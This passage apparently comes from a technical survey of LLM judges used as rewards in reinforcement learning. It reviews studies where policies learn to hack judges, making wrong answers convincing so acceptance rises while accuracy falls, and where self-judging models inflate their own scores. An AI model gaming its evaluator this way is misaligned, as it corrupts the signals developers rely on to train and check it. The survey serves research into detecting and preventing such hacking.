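| 8B, imitating low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | fell severely |
| 8B, imitating medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | better, but below high effort |
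| 4B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | very high |
| 8B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | very high |

A judge's static agreement with the gold evaluator is a weak predictor of how well policies trained against it turn out. The judge with the highest agreement in the table is an answer-only judge whose policies collapsed. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator less than either 14B judge did, yet the policies it trained received very high gold grades.

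gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics, one for each instruction, and the judge used them both in its own training and when it rewarded the policies. They raised a trained 14B judge's agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7. They raised an untrained one's from 41.7 to 60.9, still far below the trained judge without rubrics, so knowing the gold evaluator's criteria evidently did not substitute for its reasoning.

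Some judges skipped the imitation stage and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. They still reasoned before every grade, and the 4B judge lost less than a point of agreement. Yet policies trained against them hacked them in the same way that other policies hacked the answer-only judges. Reasoning was therefore not enough, and the judges had to learn to reason as the gold evaluator did.

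Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, as well as its verdicts, may be critical. But a judge trained to imitate the gold evaluator could also pick up its weaknesses. A policy that learned to mislead the judge would then mislead the gold evaluator too, and both scores would rise together. Given what the policies wrote, this explanation seems at least as likely.

The results for reasoning effort fit both explanations. Low-effort judges wrote 43 tokens on average, medium-effort ones 200 and high-effort ones 982. More effort led to higher gold grades, but it also gave the judge more of the gold evaluator's reasoning to copy.

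A pairwise version, which rewarded a response for each win over the others in its group, led to the same result. The trained 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator's choice 94.8% of the time, against 90.0% for the answer-only judge. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold grades, and it again did so by misleading the judges. That policy scored 86.2% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard V2, compared with 39.1% for the pointwise version. Rewarding wins instead of grades did not prevent this kind of hacking, and it made training take about six times as long.

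### A gold evaluator that only answers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied creative writing using pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. The story with more votes was labelled as better. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to name the better story without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used this model as the gold evaluator and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts for about 22,000 more pairs.

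The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts without giving them reasoning to imitate. GRPO raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The judge reached only 64.7% when trained to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, and 60.7% when trained with STaR. STaR had also failed to help Mahan and colleagues' judge on general instructions.

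The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than the answer-only judges at all five sizes. A majority vote over several verdicts raised accuracy a little further, but the researchers used single verdicts in training to save computation.

The researchers used the judges to train Qwen3 policies by online DPO for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If its verdicts contradicted each other, the researchers dropped the pair. The gold evaluator then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

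The table shows how far the policy trained with an answer-only judge led the one trained with a reasoning judge when each is measured at its peak.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
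| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Training against answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead across all eight was 126 points, which is about a 67% win rate. Five of the intervals exclude zero. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from comparing stories, and each policy was trained only once, so repeating the training could change some of the results.

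The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, losing 130 points on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, a 4B policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from its training judge kept rising. By then, a policy whose judge was the same model before it was trained as a judge had a higher gold rating, at 542. Larger policies declined sooner. With the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training.

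#### Judge size and checkpoints

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a 4B policy, answer-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, where the 8B judge led to a peak rating of 1,507 and the 14B judge to 1,451. Liu and colleagues also found that larger answer-only judges were better, because they delayed the collapse.

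Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with unfinished versions of the 4B reasoning judge. The judge's static accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Although this is a single comparison, the two judges had the same format, size and training method, so it shows more cleanly than the comparison between formats that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a judge may therefore not have the best one for training policies.

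#### Reasons for doubt

The high gold ratings don't mean the stories were good. With the 4B policy and the 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. Someone who read ten stories would object to the repetition, though a reader comparing only two might not.

The researchers also had a second model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the two kinds of training in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which shows no clear preference. The leads of 135 and 269 points under the gold evaluator in those settings would predict about 60. Much of the advantage may therefore depend on which model grades the stories.

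### Comparing the two designs

The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on votes, answers only |
| Training of answer-only judges | Imitating gold grades | Imitating gold verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitating gold reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
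| Judge's output | Mostly grades from 0 to 9 | The better of two stories |
| Training of policies | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Better judges, by gold grade | Reasoning | Answer-only |

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. In the creative-writing study, the gold evaluator produced no reasoning for the judges to imitate. Those judges most resemble the ones that Liu and colleagues trained without the imitation stage, which policies also learned to hack. So neither study found that reinforcement learning alone produces a reasoning judge that holds up when policies are trained against it, and the first study succeeded only with imitation.

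In each study, the judges that trained the better policies used the same format as the gold evaluator. A judge that works the same way as the gold evaluator may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text, so a policy that scores well with one also scores well with the other. Raychev and colleagues suggest a related explanation. When a policy's writing moves away from the training data, trained judges may revert to the preferences of the models they came from, and answer-only judges may share more of these preferences with an answer-only gold evaluator. They propose testing this by comparing the gold evaluator with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training.

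The match is only an observation, since neither study had gold evaluators of both formats score the same policies. Two results also suggest that format alone is not the cause. Liu's reasoning judges without the imitation stage had the same format as the gold evaluator, but the policies trained against them still collapsed. In the creative-writing study, the second judge answered without reasoning, like the gold evaluator, but showed no clear preference for the policies trained against answer-only judges.

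*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that doesn't fit the idea that a match with the gold evaluator's format decides the outcome. Untrained judges graded medical and scientific answers against rubrics, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. After GRPO, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons, while writing it before the verdict and writing none did so in three each. If the format match were decisive, writing the critique first should have done best.

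The order of critique and verdict mattered most with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5 3B. On one test of science questions, a 1.5B policy scored 37.1% when this judge wrote its critique first, 39.8% when it wrote none and 41.4% when it wrote the critique last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, most differences were about a percentage point or less.

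### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse reward

Static accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect training much more than others. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let $\ell_{\text{right}}$ be the loss on a pair with the right label and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss when the judge swaps the two responses. The mistake changes the gradient that updates the policy by

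$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much more strongly the policy favours the better response than the frozen reference model does, and $\beta$ is DPO's constant. The size and direction of $\nabla \Delta$ vary from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. The pairs also come from the current policy, not the test set. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for their results but did not measure the gradients.

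Some mistakes can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of responses to a single prompt. In the simplest case, each response $y$ has a score, and the policy's probabilities depend on these scores. Training changes the score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A response that the policy seldom writes therefore gains ground slowly, even if it is excellent.

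Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer half the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a useless one the rest of the time. The table compares a judge that grades all of these correctly with one that wrongly scores the mediocre answer zero.

| | Correct rewards | Mediocre answer wrongly given 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for mediocre answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward for excellent answer | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.26 | 0.01 |
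| Growth of mediocre answer | 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.12 | 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.005 |
| Growth of excellent answer | 0.01 × 0.74 = +0.007 | 0.01 × 0.99 = +0.010 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's score initially grows 16 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. The judge's mistake removes that risk. Shang and colleagues also prove that mistakes about responses the policy almost never writes have little effect over a limited period of training. They built measures of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted a reward model's value in training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

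A less accurate judge can also be more informative. When gpt-oss-20b graded each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues measured it. Yet the grades led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties. This fits Malik and colleagues' view that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

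### What a learned gold evaluator cannot show

A gold evaluator can reveal reward hacking because its grades can fall while the training reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the growing gap between a training judge's grades and a stronger model's, and points out that a constant bias in either one can't make the gap grow. If the gold evaluator is always half a point too generous, its whole curve is half a point higher, but any fall in the curve is the same size.

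When the two scores diverge, the policy has learned something that raises one evaluator's score and not the other's. But scores that rise together don't prove that the policy has improved, because it may have found a weakness that both evaluators share. The policy in Liu's study found such a weakness, and the researchers had to read its outputs to discover this because the gold grades alone would not have revealed it.

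Measuring a gold evaluator's accuracy before the policy is trained doesn't solve this problem either. The creative-writing evaluator agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human stories, but that figure doesn't measure how often people would agree with it about the stories a policy writes after hundreds of steps of training. And when judges learn from the gold evaluator's labels, they are especially likely to pick up its weaknesses.

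### Training on problems with known answers

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so no learned gold evaluator is needed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. The judges were ordinary models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to judge. Each read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" directly. The reward was the judge's confidence in "Yes", rescaled to behave like a probability.

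The table gives results for eight of the twelve combinations of judge and policy. Accuracy is the share of 200 held-out problems that the policy solved, and acceptance is the share of its answers to those problems that the judge accepted. AUC is the chance, measured before the reinforcement learning, that the judge scores a correct answer from the policy higher than a wrong one.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Acceptance, start to step 150 |
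|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
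| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |

Acceptance rose in all eight, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Across all twelve combinations, no policy's average accuracy rose by more than four points at any stage of training.

To check whether the policies could have learned more from this training, Wang repeated it with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' rewards explain its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have had nothing to do with the judges. The large drops can still be attributed to the judges.

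The accepted errors were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the solution with a reward of 0.82.

Better judges were harder to fool. Wang measured this with the fooled fraction, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts late in training, adjusted for those it accepted at the start:

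$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value at the start. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, FPR rose from 27% to 86%, for a fooled fraction of about 0.8. Across the twelve combinations, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC, so judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less.

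A static measure therefore predicted something about training here, perhaps because AUC was calculated on answers from the policy that the judge was about to train, not on a general test set. The prediction was still rough, since the Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 3B judges had nearly the same AUC with the 0.5B policy but fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.82. The margin of error is also wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, because there were only twelve combinations and they share judges and policies.

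Developers who monitor accuracy during training could miss this problem. In most runs, the policy's accuracy on its training problems rose at first because its sampled answers became more like those to which it already assigned the highest probability. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points when its answers were sampled. When it always chose the most probable next word, its accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

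Since none of these judges could reason first, the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped. A written check like GenRM's might well have caught the faulty sum in the pictures problem. But Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that telling judges to recompute the answer did not fix a similar problem. Qwen3 policies there trained on their own judgements of GSM8K answers, with reasoning suppressed, and the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the errors.

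Zhou's successful remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before it saw the policy's. With that reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4 judged mathematics better when given a solution it had written in a separate run. Zhou's result suggests that the same precaution can also keep a policy from learning to fool the judge that trains it, at least on problems with a single right answer.

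## Models that generate and judge their own work

In Zhou's experiment, one model wrote the answers and judged them, and it learned to make its errors more convincing. Other developers have had better results from combining the two roles. Doing so is attractive because a fixed judge catches fewer errors as the model it judges improves, while a model that judges its own work could improve at both tasks together.

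### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 model-written evaluations that agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored each response out of 5 three times, and the three scores were averaged. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt, and started the next round with the retrained model.

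After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The example evaluations had already raised that agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement in judging came from data that people had helped to select. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, which may have helped them win. The model made little progress in mathematics, and its score on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

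This training improved the model's judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a third role, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same response and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains it to write judgements like the ones it picked. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the third role.

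The judging soon stopped improving. After one round, the model preferred the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. After two rounds, the average score it gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Nothing outside the model corrected its judgements once the loop began, so a preference for high scores could reinforce itself. The researchers trained the judging in only the first two rounds. By the end, when the model picked the best and worst of seven responses, GPT-4 agreed with it 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the version without the third role.

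### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of self-judging. A program can't grade an ordinary written proof by its final answer, because many proofs have none and a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a verifier to grade proofs and training a generator to write them. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both abilities. The final model both writes and grades proofs.

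#### The verifier and its second check

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any problems it finds and gives a grade $s'$. If the mathematicians' grade is $s$, its reward for the grade is

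$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing errors that don't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the grade. Its own grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$, then became part of the verifier's reward:

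$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier now loses its reward if it invents an error, even when its grade is right.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. Some of that rise could be reward hacking, because the verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier. Mathematicians' grades for the new analyses would be better evidence. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, scoring a judge's reasons also improved its verdicts, but here the benefit, if real, is a more reliable list of errors. That would help the generator, which uses such lists to revise its proofs.

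#### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

At first, the generator was a poor judge of its own proofs. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The team therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76 \, R_Y + 0.24 \, R_{\text{score}} \, R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

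$R_Y$ is the verifier's grade for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ now measures how close the generator's grade for its own proof is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the generator's written self-assessment. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, which requires a written self-assessment of perfect quality.

| Verifier's grade | Generator grades itself 1 | Generator grades itself 0.5 | Generator grades itself 0 |
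|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

When a proof has failed, the generator gets a reward of up to 0.24 if it reports the failure and 0 if it claims success. A correct proof gets at least 0.76, which is more than the 0.62 a flawed proof can get even if the generator reports its errors. The second term should also help on very hard problems. If every proof in a GRPO group gets a grade of 0, the first term provides no training signal, but the self-assessments can still differ.

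The verifier determines which proofs count as correct, so if it and the generator both miss the same error, the generator earns the full reward for a wrong proof. This is a real risk because each model starts from weights that the other helped train.

#### New proofs as training data

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new examples. Grading these by hand is slow. Shao and colleagues automated it by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times:

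1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model writes several second checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the error.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest grade that appeared, the proof gets that grade. If no reported error survives the second checks, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to mathematicians.

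Repeating the analysis helps with errors that the verifier finds only occasionally. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if the verifier always misses an error, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't say how often.

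#### Competition results

For each of the hardest problems, the final model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then searched for a better proof in rounds. In each round, it took the 64 proofs with the best average grades, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds, so it could produce about 8,000 revised proofs of a single problem.

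Mathematicians then graded the best proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified the real errors in its proofs. These results are strong evidence that the model could judge its own work, because people confirmed them. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but their own verifier graded those proofs.

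The competition results don't show how much combining the generator and judge roles contributed. Measuring this would require a comparison with a generator that had the same verifier and computation but no reward for self-assessment.

### JudgeRLVR

DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a model both to write solutions and to judge them, so it can't show whether one ability improves the other. GenRM's joint training had tested whether practice at solving problems helps a model verify solutions. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse by training a model to judge solutions before training it to write them.

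The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B and 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model and a smaller one each wrote eight solutions to every problem, and the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The model then learned to judge these solutions, reading only the finished solution without the long reasoning before it, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. After 145 steps of judging, it trained for 105 steps on solving problems, with a reward for the right final answer. The comparison model spent all 250 steps on solving.

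The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and five tests of other subjects, including science, coding and logic. Length is in tokens.

| Training | Mathematics | Length | Other subjects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% | 9,100 |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% | 9,800 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% | 8,500 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% | 12,400 |
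| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% | 9,100 |

Judging first raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.7 points over ordinary training and shortened the average output by 37%. (Duo and colleagues give 42%, the average of the reductions on the five tests.) Accuracy rose most on problems from a hard student competition, from 60.8% to 70.0%. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.2%, but the outputs were less than a third as long.

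Training only to judge improved mathematical problem-solving about as much as training only to solve. *Learning to Self-Verify* had found the same with smaller Qwen models. Outside mathematics, the judging stage accounts for nearly all of the gain, since the model trained only to judge scored within 0.3 points of the full method. The order of training did not affect accuracy in mathematics, but starting with the two tasks mixed led to lower accuracy on other subjects. Duo and colleagues trained one model once in each way, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

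They suggest that a model that can recognise faulty reasoning abandons unpromising paths sooner. This is supported by a drop in the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait" during the solving stage. Another possible explanation is that the judging stage taught the model a briefer style, because its prompt called for a concise analysis, while the solving prompt called for step-by-step thinking. However, the model trained only to judge still wrote long solutions in mathematics, which weakens this second explanation. Repeating the judging stage with a neutral prompt would help to separate the two.

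JudgeRLVR is good evidence that learning to evaluate can improve generation. It doesn't test self-scoring, because the rewards in both stages came from a program with access to the correct answers rather than from the model's verdicts.

### Self-scoring outside mathematics

At least one leading developer now has a model score its own responses on tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, trained without scalar reward models. For these tasks, the policy itself serves as the generative reward model and evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to respond and to judge. The developers credit this design with "highly robust scoring" from only a small set of human annotations. Their account doesn't separate the benefit of combining the roles from the benefit of the rubrics, so it is better evidence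 that the method is practical at scale than that it works better than a separate judge.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which it trained on open-ended tasks in medicine, science and research using several judges, including the policy itself. Self-judging worked nearly as well as using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 30B as the judge. This is surprising because larger judges had generally produced better policies in the creative-writing experiments. The result suggests that a small model can sometimes supply a useful reward, although all the judges may have shared the same weaknesses.

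### Do judges favour their own text?

A model that judges its own work might prefer it simply because the model wrote it. Earlier studies measured this self-preference by how often a judge chose its own response when the other was better. But a judge usually gives a worse response when the question is hard for it, and it may then judge badly no matter who wrote the responses.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's response was worse than a reference model's. They then replaced the judge's response with one from a third model that was also worse than the reference. If $s_J(a, b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers response $a$ to $b$, the self-preference on a question is

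$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

Here $o_J$ is the judge's own response, $o_K$ the third model's and $o_R$ the reference model's. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being better and gives another model's wrong answer 55%. The older method would measure a bias of 60 points, but only 5 of those points depend on who wrote the answer.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias measured the old way remained. The remainder varied widely between models.

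| Judge | Test | Preference for its own worse response | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The low overall figure could mislead developers, because self-preference was often strongest in the larger models, which developers are more likely to use as judges. Some estimates are based on few examples, such as 58 for Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and the Qwen models often showed more of it when they reasoned. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

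### Errors that other judges also accept

Roytburg and colleagues' control removes only the part of the bias that depends on who wrote the response. A judge that accepts everyone's wrong answers shows no self-preference but still judges its own work badly. Zhou measured this larger problem with newer models. After Qwen3 4B trained on its own judgements of GSM8K answers, other models judged its wrong answers.

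| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original version | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

The policy had trained only against its own verdicts, yet models from other families also became more likely to accept its errors. Using a separate judge would therefore have reduced the problem but not removed it. Rewarding only answers that three judges from different families all accepted didn't help. With that reward, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

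The experiment behind these figures suppressed the policy's reasoning, which made self-judging look worse by leaving many errors to exploit. When the models could reason normally, they solved 76 to 88% of the problems before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the policy learned to fool the judge in three of five runs. The risk is greatest on problems at the limit of what a model can do, where developers have the most to gain from training.

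The problem can appear without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each coding problem and choose one by its own judgement. Compared with taking one at random, this raised the share of programs that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 percentage points to 59.

### Anchoring the judge to checkable tasks

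The usual reply is that developers can keep a self-judging model accurate by training it partly on tasks with known answers. Zhou's control supports this for the tasks with known answers. When the model was rewarded for matching the correct answer, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about three points. JudgeRLVR's judging stage also used known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 began with mathematicians' grades. The Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding loops used human data only at the start, before the model began to judge its own responses.

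It is less clear how far this protection extends to tasks nobody can check. A model could learn to judge arithmetic accurately and still overrate its own essays. JudgeRLVR's gains outside mathematics don't show whether this happens, because they measure how well the model answers questions, not how well it judges. For proofs, developers can also use a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Shao and colleagues note that a system called Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad this way.

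Zhou's other remedy, having the judge commit to its own answer first, helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, it cut an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but widened the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 points to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

For essays or advice, Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead. CE-RM's judge does something similar by writing its criteria before it sees any response. But that judge was a separate model with fixed weights, so the results don't show whether writing criteria first would protect a model that judges its own work.
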